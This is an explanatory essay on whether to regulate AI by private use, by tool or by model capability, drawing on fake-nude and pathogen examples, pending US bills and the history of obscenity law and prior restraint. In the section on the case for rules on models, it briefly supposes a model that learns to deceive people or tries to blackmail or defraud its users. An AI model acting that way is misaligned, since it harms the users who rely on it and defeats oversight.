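# Regulating AI by Private Use or by Model Capability: Lessons from Obscenity Law and Prior Restraint

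## What is the difference between regulating uses, tools and models?

A legislature can regulate how people use artificial intelligence (AI), by forbidding certain acts. It can also regulate tools, by setting conditions on the products that companies offer, or models, by putting duties on those that reach some level of ability. The choice is hardest where the use is private. A person who asks an AI system for a story or a picture at home, and keeps the result, is doing something close to reading, and American courts have argued for decades about how far the state may control what people read and watch. The Supreme Court let states ban the sale of obscene films (roughly, sexual material too offensive and too worthless for constitutional protection) but did not let them punish a man for keeping such films in his house. Other cases limit prior restraint, which is the government stopping expression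 before publication. Britain, Canada and the European Union have sometimes chosen differently.

### From developer to user

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which a developer trains the model, a deployer adapts it to some purpose, a user gets output from it, and a recipient experiences the effects without having helped produce them. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the service. Here, "provider" means the company that offers an AI system to users, whether or not it trained the model.

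Nobody in the chain from developer to user has both full knowledge and full control. Users know best what they intend to do, but may not know about faults introduced earlier. The companies that customise a model work closest to the harm, but are often smaller and less skilled than its developer.

Lawyers also separate the model from the system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes using "model" only for the trained parameters and their architecture, so the chat window, content filter and age check are part of the system. Companies blur this distinction in practice, as when Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. Who has to act depends on the distinction, because only the developer can retrain a model, while whoever runs the service can change the filter.

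The three kinds of rule take hold at different points on this chain:

- A **use-based rule** permits or forbids what a person does with an AI system, whatever the system can do. It binds the user.
- A **tool rule** governs what a company may offer to users, such as a feature, a safeguard or an age limit. It binds the provider.
- A **capability rule** applies to a model because of what the model can do, or because of a stand-in such as the amount of computation that went into training it. It mostly binds the developer, often before the public has touched the model.

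Regulating a single-purpose product is nearly the same as regulating its use. Software that classifies tumours has one use, so a rule about the software is a rule about that use. The two differ for general-purpose models, which have many uses. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares such models to a Swiss army knife and notes that knives are governed by many separate rules: limits on carrying some types in public, bans in aircraft cabins, licences for surgeons, and criminal law for stabbings. No developer can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model, and most of it will be harmless.

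### What counts as private

Private use means an individual's use for personal purposes, where nobody else receives the results. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. It puts duties on "deployers", and the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone using a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity".

People call at least three different situations private, and the law can see into them to very different degrees.

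People can run a model on their own computers without going through a company. Prosecutors in Wisconsin say Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, did this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. According to Law.co's text of *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a federal appeals court opinion, he allegedly installed the program on a laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and made hundreds of sexual images of children who do not exist. Police became involved only because he allegedly sent images to a minor over Instagram, and Meta, Instagram's owner, reported the message.

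A conversation on a company's server is different, even if it feels the same to the user, because the provider usually holds a copy and can examine it. The closest settled practice concerns stored files. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026) summarises a case in which the storage company Dropbox alerted the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children that Adam Blocker was keeping child sexual abuse material on its servers. Blocker argued that this was in effect a government search, and the court was skeptical.

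Once a user shares the output, the use is no longer private. Other people can see the image, complain about it and have it taken down. The federal Take It Down Act, which applies at this stage, makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to run a notice-and-removal process, as MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* notes.

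### One fake nude, three kinds of rule

Suppose a man uses AI to turn a photograph of a colleague into a realistic nude without her consent, and he shows the picture to nobody.

In England and Wales he has committed a crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, made it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without her consent or a reasonable belief that she consents. The offence has been in force since February 6, 2026, and is complete once the image exists, even if he never shares it. The maximum sentence is six months for now, and he has a defence if he proves a reasonable excuse. *SF 5271*, introduced in the Minnesota Legislature in May 2026, would go further by making the same act a felony punishable by up to two years in prison. A use-based rule can also apply later, as in the Take It Down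 Act, under which he would not be liable until he published the picture.

If he worked on his own laptop, almost nobody could find out except a partner who picked up the machine or police who searched it for some other reason. Parliament seems to have expected late discovery. Magistrates' courts normally need a charge within six months of the offence, but here prosecutors have up to three years, so long as they act within six months of having enough evidence. If he used an online service, the provider could know at once, and the British government has moved to make use of that. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) confirms a plan to list the creation offence as a "priority" offence under the Online Safety Act, which brings heavier duties for online services. The rule about what users do would then, in part, require companies to look for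 violations.

Under a tool rule, whoever offers a prohibited tool breaks the law, and does so before the user has typed anything. The EU's ban on "nudification" systems, which took effect on December 2, 2026, is a tool rule. Under the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the market if it is intended to make nudified images, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The regulation also bans "deployers" from using a system for this purpose, but that term excludes people acting for purely personal reasons. On a plain reading, those people break no EU rule, though they may well break a national criminal law. Minnesota's nudification law, in force since August 2026, likewise binds whoever owns or controls the service.

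Detection is far easier here because a regulator, a journalist or a rival can open the website and see what it does without looking at any user's pictures.

Rules on tools are also hard to apply to a man using his own laptop. If he downloaded a general image model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download and run) and altered it himself, its supplier may have taken every reasonable precaution, and no company is present when he makes the image. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* partly addresses this. Since June 29, 2026, it has been an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or adapt a "thing", which includes a program, for use as a generator of such images. A man who modifies a model at home for this purpose could therefore himself count as the toolmaker, but the authorities would still need a way to find out what is on his laptop.

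A capability rule would probably miss the man altogether, because such rules mostly aim at the largest models, not at image generators that run on a laptop. Even if he used a covered model, nobody would break the rule when he made his picture, provided the developer had carried out the required tests and reported them honestly. Regulators and outside evaluators looking for a breach would examine the model and its paperwork, not the man. A legislature could instead restrict every model that can render a realistic nude of a real person, but that would catch general image models with many lawful uses, including in medicine and art. The EU's legislators declined to do this. According to the recitals, their ban should not stop providers "from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

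### When the harmful act is too late

Now change the request. A user asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily between people, and means to release it.

The law can still help if it responds to the fake nude after some delay. The British offence treats making the image as a wrong in itself, but the damage grows mainly as the picture spreads, and a court can order its removal, award damages and punish the man. A conviction after an epidemic repairs very little, and the threat of prison may not deter a person willing to cause one.

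Use-based laws can apply before an attack. In the United States, it is already a federal crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt to do so. But prosecutors have to learn of the plan in time, and nobody else can see what a user asks a model running on a private computer. This creates pressure to regulate providers and developers too. A tool rule can require the provider to refuse questions about making such weapons, and a capability rule can require the developer to test the model for this knowledge before release and to remove or contain it. With open weights, release is the developer's last chance to control the model, because users can strip out the refusals and nobody can recall the copies.

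*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues for working at this level because a restriction inside the model is more reliable than requiring every company that builds on it to add its own overlapping safeguard. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), however, would let technical properties decide the level of scrutiny only in narrow circumstances, and would strengthen other barriers along the path to harm. For a pathogen, those could include controls on laboratories and on firms that sell synthetic DNA. Early intervention also obstructs legitimate work, because a model that refuses an attacker's questions will also refuse similar ones from vaccine researchers and biology students.

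### The constitutional vocabulary

The First Amendment to the US Constitution provides that "Congress shall make no law … abridging the freedom of speech". It restrains government at every level but not companies. A provider can therefore decline to draw a nude without violating anyone's First Amendment rights, but a statute that forces it to decline might violate them.

Obscenity is one of a few categories of expression that the First Amendment does not protect. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions: the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nudity alone is not enough, so the picture of the colleague may well not qualify. Sexual material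 made with real children is a separate unprotected category, whether or not it is obscene.

When a law burdens protected speech, judges test it at one of two levels. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. Most laws fail this test, which judges normally apply to laws that single out speech for its content, such as a ban on fake nudes. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It usually governs laws that burden speech only incidentally. The choice of level often decides the outcome. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that made pornography sites check their visitors' ages, and upheld it.

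A facial challenge attacks a law as a whole, and in speech cases it succeeds if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its legitimate ones. An as-applied challenge concerns one party's conduct, and the judges "examine only the facts of the case before us", as the *Anderegg* opinion puts it. A statute can survive a facial challenge and still fail an as-applied one. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected a facial challenge to the ban on possessing obscene images of minors, and it relied on that ruling again in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit held the same provision unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's alleged possession at home. The provision remains in force, and Anderegg still faces charges for producing and distributing the images.

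The rules also differ in when they take effect. A criminal law punishes expression afterwards, when a jury can look at what the speaker said. A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops expression before publication. American courts presume such restraints invalid, partly because the public never sees what the censor removed. The British offence of making a fake nude punishes people after they have made the image. A requirement to get official approval before releasing a model looks more like a licence, though whether the prior restraint doctrine applies depends on whether a model is expression.

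European law has no such presumption. The EU regulation's recitals call the nudification ban an interference with freedom of expression but defend it as justified, closely tailored and proportionate.

### How to compare the rules

Rules on uses, tools and models can be compared by whether they reduce the harm, whether anyone can enforce them, and how much they limit privacy and free expression.

A rule's **effectiveness** is how far it reduces the harm itself. Good evidence would be a fall in the number of victims or of images in circulation after the rule takes effect, preferably compared with a place without the rule. Website traffic is a weaker proxy. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports a German think tank's count of over 38 million worldwide visits to the ten leading nudification sites in October 2026, more than six million of them from the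 EU. Repeating that count in a year would provide some evidence about the EU ban's effect, but a drop could also mean that users had moved to models on their own machines.

**Enforceability** is whether the authorities can detect a breach, identify who is responsible and reach them. Evidence of it comes from investigations, convictions, fines and takedown times. On the day the EU ban began to apply, nine of the ten sites were still online, and the only one that seemed to have gone was under Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the result does show that the threat of fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover does not remove a website by itself, and that a company's location matters.

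**Harm to civil liberties** is the hardest to measure. It includes the lawful requests that systems refuse, the innocent people whose accounts companies flag, and the questions people stop asking because someone may be reading. Evidence of it includes court rulings, error rates and surveys of users. The harm depends on how a rule is enforced as well as what it says. A ban on making fake nudes of real people forbids very little that anyone would defend, but if the only way to enforce it is to scan every user's private conversations, nearly all of the harm falls on people who never made one.

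## Who argues for rules on use, who for rules on models, and why?

Supporters of use-based rules often start from history. Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, points out in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that no single law governs how computers are built, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable. Congress did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, and the law applied to people who misused them. He argues that if someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not restrict how hammers are made.

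Rules on use work for hammers, but governments also regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, because punishing someone after a crash or a poisoning comes too late for the victims. The two sides disagree partly about which of these products an AI model most resembles.

Perault also argues that rules on models protect nobody directly. A fraudster who uses AI is just as liable whether or not the developer filed a safety plan. Perault would rather enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and deceptive trade, and give prosecutors technical training. Much of his essay is about the cost of compliance, to which large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and startups cannot. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, so it stands to gain from the policy he recommends. His argument about cost may still be right, but he gives no figures, and the argument is much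 weaker against a law that exempts small companies.

### Whose use do they mean?

Perault's examples of harmful use are fraud, civil rights violations and sharing intimate images without consent. Each has a victim who may find out and complain. The examples do not include private uses such as making a fake nude of a colleague and showing it to nobody.

Other advocates of rules on use choose similar examples. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, compared a model to a web browser, a calculator or a word processor, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody misuses it. He was writing in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill that September. Howard wanted rules for high-risk uses in healthcare, criminal justice and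 critical infrastructure, where the users are mostly hospitals, courts and utilities. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* bases its proposal on HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of patient data, which binds healthcare providers and insurers. According to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that disagrees with them, NVIDIA and IBM have suggested leaving airline AI to airline regulators and medical AI to medical regulators.

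*Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews Take the Right Approach to Regulating AI* offers a better reason than history for regulating use. When someone asks a model to write a product review, the request doesn't show whether the person bought the product or is a spammer. The paper therefore supports the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in pursuing fake reviews rather than the makers of models. The same text can be honest or fraudulent depending on facts outside the conversation, and a rule on use can take account of those facts. But a fake review does its damage when the spammer posts it, and at that point other people can see it too. If the text stays on a laptop, the authorities have even less information about its purpose than the model had.

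Most of these advocates have in mind either an institution's use of AI or an individual's crime against someone else. Their arguments don't easily apply to private use. A hospital keeps records and expects inspections, and inspectors don't have to read anyone's private writing. If anything, Perault's principle that people should answer for the harm they do to others suggests leaving most private use alone.

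*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, makes a constitutional argument against licensing models, which it likens to prior restraint. Even if the comparison is right, it protects the developer who wants to publish a model but would not stop a legislature from punishing what someone later makes with that model at home.

### The case for rules on models

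The Center for AI Policy argues against regulating general-purpose models by use because they can be misused in too many ways, improve too quickly and might escape human control. It accepts that regulating by use made sense when nearly every AI system did one narrow job and regulators could set higher standards for the risky ones. It now proposes a central regulator that would sort models into tiers by signs of their capability and place heavier duties on the more capable ones.

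In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that listing uses is difficult because legislators would have to identify the main risks of each use in advance, when most legislators are generalists and some of the uses don't exist yet. Rules on models have this problem too, because a regulator who cannot predict how people will use a model may not know which of its abilities to worry about. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves call the nature of dangerous model properties "murky and contested".

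Advocates of rules on models have a stronger case when the danger arises during training. A model might learn to deceive people, for instance, and its users would have little chance of noticing or correcting that. A rule about how people may use an AI system would not protect a user if the system tried to blackmail or defraud them.

The other main argument for rules on models is that courts cannot undo some harms, such as an epidemic. This argument does cover private use, because an attacker may work alone. But it supports intervention only to prevent a few kinds of catastrophe, which do not include fake nudes or fraudulent loan applications.

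### Which rules reach further?

Perault presents use-based rules as the lighter option. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, disagreed in a 2024 list of theses on AI. He wrote that regulating by use or risk often covers far more activity than a rule aimed at the technology, though it may sound friendlier to markets, and cited the EU's AI Act as an example. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went further, arguing that regulating use means checking "everyone's 'use' of everything" and ends in universal surveillance, whereas a developer can comply with a rule on models and leave its users free.

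Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper, quoted both men in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* and accused them of confusing two policies. One regulates each anticipated use of AI, such as in classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. The other, which Ball favoured, regulates conduct, so fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster used. Ball argued that legislators should update the law only where it is too burdensome or where AI enables a new crime.

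Ball's example was the EU's ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. In a live demonstration of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, a researcher had just pointed a phone camera at his face and asked the model how he felt. A manager may lawfully guess an employee's mood from their expression, so Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT from doing the same. One possible reason is that software can monitor every face in an office all day and keep a record. But the example shows how a rule on one use can restrict a harmless feature of a general product.

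A reply under the post, evidently from Hammond, said that Ball had just made Hammond's point by showing that the EU's use-based approach was far too broad. By 2025 Ball was making much the same argument. He and Ramakrishnan wrote that use-based regulation can be as onerous as regulating models, and "often much more so", because it covers more activities by more people.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence is HB 1709, a bill that Texas seriously considered until March 2025. Legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states. The bill would have required companies to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that small steps along the way could count. A company that advertised a job on social media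 might have needed an assessment because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, and perhaps another if it used a chatbot to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, but they note that the bill exempted small businesses, so the example fits a larger employer better. They add that such paperwork pushes decisions about AI up to senior management, when new technologies usually spread through experiments lower in the company.

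HB 1709 is good evidence that a use-based rule can be badly drafted and expensive, but it covered corporate users, so it is weak evidence about private use. The EU's ban on emotion recognition likewise applies to workplaces and schools.

Only Mowshowitz's warning bears directly on private life. It is exaggerated for businesses, since a regulator can audit a bank's lending software without monitoring the whole population. It is closer to the truth for a person alone with a model, because routine enforcement would require monitoring that person's use. A legislature can avoid such monitoring by accepting that the police will discover few breaches, as Parliament seems to have done with fake nudes made at home. Regulating developers also limits users' freedom, because the refusals a developer builds into a model apply to everyone who uses it.

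Ball's alternative of regulating conduct doesn't settle much here either. Fraud and murder have victims, and most people already agree that they are crimes, but legislators dispute whether it should be a crime to make a picture and keep it.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose **entity-based regulation**, in which duties apply to a company because of what kind of company it is, rather than regulation of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI, which they expected to mean five to ten American firms. They prefer spending as the trigger partly because technical thresholds for models go out of date quickly.

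Some dangers also come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might connect a highly capable AI agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology to a weaker model that has it, creating a serious risk that neither posed alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A medicine, by contrast, doesn't usually become riskier after it ships, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time.

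The proposal sets out a framework but leaves most of the rules open. They could range from making large developers disclose their tests and any dangerous abilities they found to having the government supervise them as closely as nuclear power plants. Companies might split themselves up to stay under the spending limit, but according to the proposal, courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and so few firms qualify that evasion would be obvious. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* broadly agrees, favoring policy aimed at the companies that build models and at whoever controls the data and computing power.

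Private users would have no duties under such a law, and nobody would need to watch them. But the law would become less effective when dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers and to models that anyone can download. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem. They mention strict rules on the "use and possession" of powerful models as one conceivable response, but warn that these would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Regulating the largest companies may therefore only postpone the question of whether to regulate private use.

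### The Great American AI Act

A proposal in Congress would have divided these approaches between levels of government. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. States could still have regulated how people use AI, but for three years they could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

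In exchange, the federal government would have regulated the largest developers. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Each violation could have brought a penalty of up to $1 million per day. The draft thus combined a capability rule with an entity-based one.

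According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the states would have kept laws of general application and laws on what happens after deployment, including the distribution, offering and use of AI systems. It seems that a state could still make it a crime to create a fake nude, and could probably still forbid a website to offer the service, but could not forbid a company to train a model for that purpose. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, writes that the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes.

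Chatbot laws are harder to classify. Suppose a state requires companies to stop their companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with children. The law regulates a service on offer, which suggests that it would survive. But the draft defines "development" to include training, fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model) and safety testing before release. If a company can comply only by retraining the model, the law regulates development in practice. In *US Federal*, the law firm DLA Piper expected companion chatbot laws to be unaffected, while Bullock thinks some might not survive.

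The outcome would depend on how courts read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing federal preemption law uses. Bullock expects them to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court reasoned that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If the ban had been allowed, any state could have avoided the federal law by writing its slaughterhouse rules as limits on sales. A state that worded a rule about training as a rule about chatbots would face the same objection.

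The division is also awkward for privacy, because states would have kept the power to punish what people do with AI at home, where enforcement is most intrusive, but lost the power to impose duties on developers, which can work without monitoring users.

Critics mostly objected on other grounds. Some argued that building a model is the stage that matters most for safety. Worker and consumer advocates said federal preemption takes away tools that states already use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI. The White House, however, had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

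Bullock considers the draft's federal part the best framework yet proposed, because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules and license auditors on a scale that no state could match. But he would reject the draft as written, mainly because it would block state laws that legislators have not yet thought of, while the technology is changing fast. The draft was still much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025.

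The draft has not become law. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a proposal for audits and transparency reports. The bill would override state law on fewer subjects than the draft. According to PolicyRisk, states could not impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, but could still regulate use and protect minors, which would help most chatbot laws for children. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

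## What happened when the law tried to control obscene reading and viewing?

Obscenity law is the longest-running attempt to regulate expression by its content and by what people do with it. For more than a century, British and American governments used seizures, fines and prison to keep sexual material from readers and viewers. Judges struggled throughout to define what was forbidden, and officials found it much easier to catch sellers than readers.

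### From *Hicklin* to Comstock

In *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), an English court considered whether magistrates could destroy copies of an anti-Catholic pamphlet about the sexual questions that priests supposedly asked women in confession. The seller wanted to discredit the Church, but the judges held that his motive was no defence. Under their test, a publication was obscene if it tended to "deprave and corrupt" people who were open to such influences and might get hold of it.

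American courts adopted the test. Justice William Brennan recalled in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973) that judges applying it assessed a work by the effect of isolated passages on the most susceptible people. A court could therefore find a serious novel or a medical book obscene because of one frank page, if a prosecutor could argue that a teenager might read it.

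The United States had few obscenity laws before about 1870, and Brennan described their enforcement as "exceedingly lax". That changed mainly because of Anthony Comstock, a Christian anti-vice campaigner. The Comstock Act of 1873 made it a crime to mail obscene material, contraceptives or information about contraceptives. Comstock became a postal inspector and helped to run the New York Society for the Suppression of Vice. New York's legislature gave the society's agents powers of search, seizure and arrest, and gave the society half the fines from its cases, so it earned more by finding more offenders.

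By his own count, Comstock was responsible for about 4,000 arrests and destroyed some 15 tons of books and nearly four million pictures. It is impossible to tell from these figures what share of the material he removed, because nobody knows how much was in circulation.

The ban on contraceptives shows how far such a law can spread. In 1936, in a case about a package of pessaries from Japan that customs officers had stopped, a federal appeals court ruled that the ban did not apply to contraceptives sent on a doctor's orders. After the ruling, the same package could be legal or illegal depending on who had ordered it and why, which an inspector could not learn by opening it.

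### Judging one work at a time

The Supreme Court abandoned the *Hicklin* approach in 1957. In *Butler v. Michigan*, it struck down a state law against selling the general public any book that might corrupt the young, because the law limited adults to reading what was fit for children. A few months later, in *Roth v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a New York dealer. He sold books, photographs and magazines and advertised them with circulars, according to the opinion as reprinted in Oregon State University's *Obscenity and Extreme Violence*.

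Brennan's opinion in *Roth* put obscenity outside the First Amendment as "utterly without redeeming social importance", but narrowed the definition. Jurors now had to consider the average person instead of the most susceptible one, and the dominant theme of the whole work instead of a single passage. They had to decide whether that theme appealed to "prurient interest", meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex, by the standards of the community at the time. In Britain, Parliament kept the words "deprave and corrupt" in the Obscene Publications Act 1959, but it too required courts to consider the work as a whole.

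The justices soon disagreed about what *Roth* meant, and no test for obscenity had five votes. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the government could not ban any sexual material for being obscene. Potter Stewart would have allowed bans only on "hard core" pornography. He declined to define it but said he knew it when he saw it. John Marshall Harlan would have given the states more freedom than the federal government. Brennan and two colleagues wanted prosecutors to prove that a work had no social value at all.

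From *Redrup v. New York* (1967) onwards, the Court reversed obscenity convictions in brief unsigned orders whenever at least five justices, each applying their own test, thought the material was not obscene. It decided 31 cases this way. Because the orders did not explain why the material was lawful, a bookseller could learn that one magazine was lawful but not whether the next one was. Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that the practice had made the Court an "unreviewable board of censorship for the 50 States".

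### *Miller* and an AI-written story

Burger wrote those words in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had advertised illustrated sex books by mass mailing. Five of his brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and called the police. In deciding the case, five justices finally agreed on a test for obscenity. The material must appeal to prurient interest, be patently offensive and lack serious value, and state law must specifically define the sexual conduct it covers.

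Jurors judge a work's prurient appeal and its value from the work as a whole, and they can apply the community standards of a single state. Burger thought it unrealistic to make the people of Maine or Mississippi accept what Las Vegas or New York City tolerates. The Court later held that jurors should judge value by what a reasonable person would find in the work, whatever the local view.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a story about two widowed neighbours who begin an affair. She gets 6,000 words. About a third is explicit sex, and the rest is competent, slightly sentimental writing about grief.

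Her lawyer would point to the 4,000 words about grief to argue that the work does not appeal to prurient interest. But it isn't clear what "the work as a whole" means when text arrives in instalments on request. If she asked for ten more scenes, all explicit, a prosecutor could treat those scenes as the work, while her lawyer would want the jury to read the entire conversation. Whether the text was offensive would depend largely on the state's list of sexual conduct and on the jurors. The lack of pictures would not be a defence, because the Court held on the same day as *Miller* that words alone can be obscene.

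The argument about value would probably decide the case. Nothing in *Miller* requires a human author, though a juror might doubt that software can produce anything serious. The grief would also have to matter to the story, because a respectable addition is not enough. Burger repeated an earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not redeem an obscene book.

A conviction seems unlikely, but no lawyer could promise her that. If she keeps the story at home, the Stanley right to possess obscene material there may protect her anyway. The uncertainty is worse for the chatbot's provider, which has to set one policy for customers in every state before a jury has judged any of the material.

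### Brennan changes his mind

On the day it decided *Miller*, the Court also ruled on two adult cinemas in Atlanta. Signs at the door warned that customers had to be 21 and that anyone offended by nudity should stay out. Investigators bought tickets, and Georgia sued to stop two of the films. The justices held, five to four, that a state may ban obscene films even when everyone in the audience is a willing adult.

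Brennan dissented. Sixteen years after writing *Roth*, he had concluded that no wording could separate obscenity from protected speech clearly enough to justify banning obscenity for adults.

He first objected that nobody had **fair notice** of what was illegal. Terms such as "patently offensive" and "serious value" vary with the experience and even the quirks of whoever applies them. A seller had to guess whether the statute covered a film and, if so, whether the Constitution allowed that. This uncertainty produced a **chilling effect**, in which people avoid lawful speech because a wrong guess could put them in prison. It also **overloaded the courts**, because nearly every case was marginal and a work's status stayed in doubt until five justices had looked at it. Even when state judges applied the test carefully, the Supreme Court could overrule them without explanation.

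Brennan considered a ban on any depiction of sexual organs, which would be perfectly clear but would also suppress a great deal of art, literature and science. He also considered letting juries decide what was obscene, which would save the justices some work but make the outcome even harder to predict. He concluded that governments should stop trying to suppress sexual material for consenting adults, but left open how far they could control its distribution to children and its display to people who did not want to see it.

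Burger answered in both majority opinions. He argued in *Miller* that dealers would have fair notice because they could be prosecuted only for hard-core material of a kind that state law had described. He added that the Constitution did not demand "god-like precision" and that judges' fatigue was no reason to abandon the law. He also pointed out that Brennan's position had the same problem, since a state that bans obscene sales to children still has to define what it is banning. This is a good point, although vagueness does less damage in a rule about children because an adult can still buy the book.

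Burger was less convincing when he wrote that there was no evidence that the stern censorship of the 19th century had limited serious literature. American customs law kept James Joyce's *Ulysses* out of the country until a judge admitted it in 1933.

Burger conceded in *Paris Adult Theatre* that nobody had conclusively linked obscene material to antisocial behaviour. He thought a legislature could act anyway, just as it regulates share trading and protects parks on unprovable assumptions. He also thought Georgia had a legitimate interest in the quality of life and the tone of commerce in its cities. Brennan replied that if a state may forbid books to improve its citizens' morals, it could order them to read other books for the same reason.

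Brennan's side lost, and the *Miller* test is still the law after more than fifty years, so this part of the law has been more stable than he feared. But according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the pornography business grew enormously in the years after the Atlanta case, while obscenity prosecutions gradually declined. Public attitudes and prosecutors' priorities were changing too, so the vagueness of the test may explain only part of this.

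### Who got caught

Almost all of these cases began when the material passed through someone else's hands. Comstock and the prosecutors of Roth and Miller pursued material sent by mail. From 1842, customs officers had powers over obscene imports. Georgia took action against cinemas in Atlanta but not against their customers. Its criminal statute covered people who sold, lent, advertised or exhibited obscene material, and covered possession only if the owner intended to do one of those things. California's law in *Miller* had the same limit.

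There were practical reasons for this. A seller has to advertise, so a police officer can pose as a customer. A parcel from abroad passes through a government office. Brochures sent to strangers will eventually reach someone who complains. Someone reading at home creates none of these openings. Even where legislators worried about the reader's morals, they could mostly enforce only a rule about trade. Burger also accepted this division on principle, writing that a drug addict's fantasies are beyond the reach of government but that the government may still regulate the sale of drugs.

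A person who generates a story with AI both produces and reads it, and there may be no parcel, shop or cinema involved. The chatbot's provider is the nearest thing to a seller. When the model runs on the reader's own computer, there is no such provider, and the only thing traded beforehand was a general-purpose program that contained no story.

### Did suppression prevent any harm?

A federal commission on obscenity and pornography reviewed the research in 1970. In a passage Brennan quoted, it reported that studies had found "no evidence to date" that explicit material plays a significant role in causing crime or delinquency among adults or young people. It added that many adults used such material for entertainment and information, and that the material sometimes seemed to help married couples talk about sex.

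This does not show that the material was harmless, because the research was new and could have missed an effect that was small or took years to appear. Two commissioners, Hill and Link, wrote a minority report, which Burger cited for "at least an arguable correlation" between obscene material and crime. But a correlation could also arise because people already inclined to offend seek the material out. The minority report made a firmer point about access, citing a national survey in which the heaviest users included adolescents, even though adults may have bought most of the pornography.

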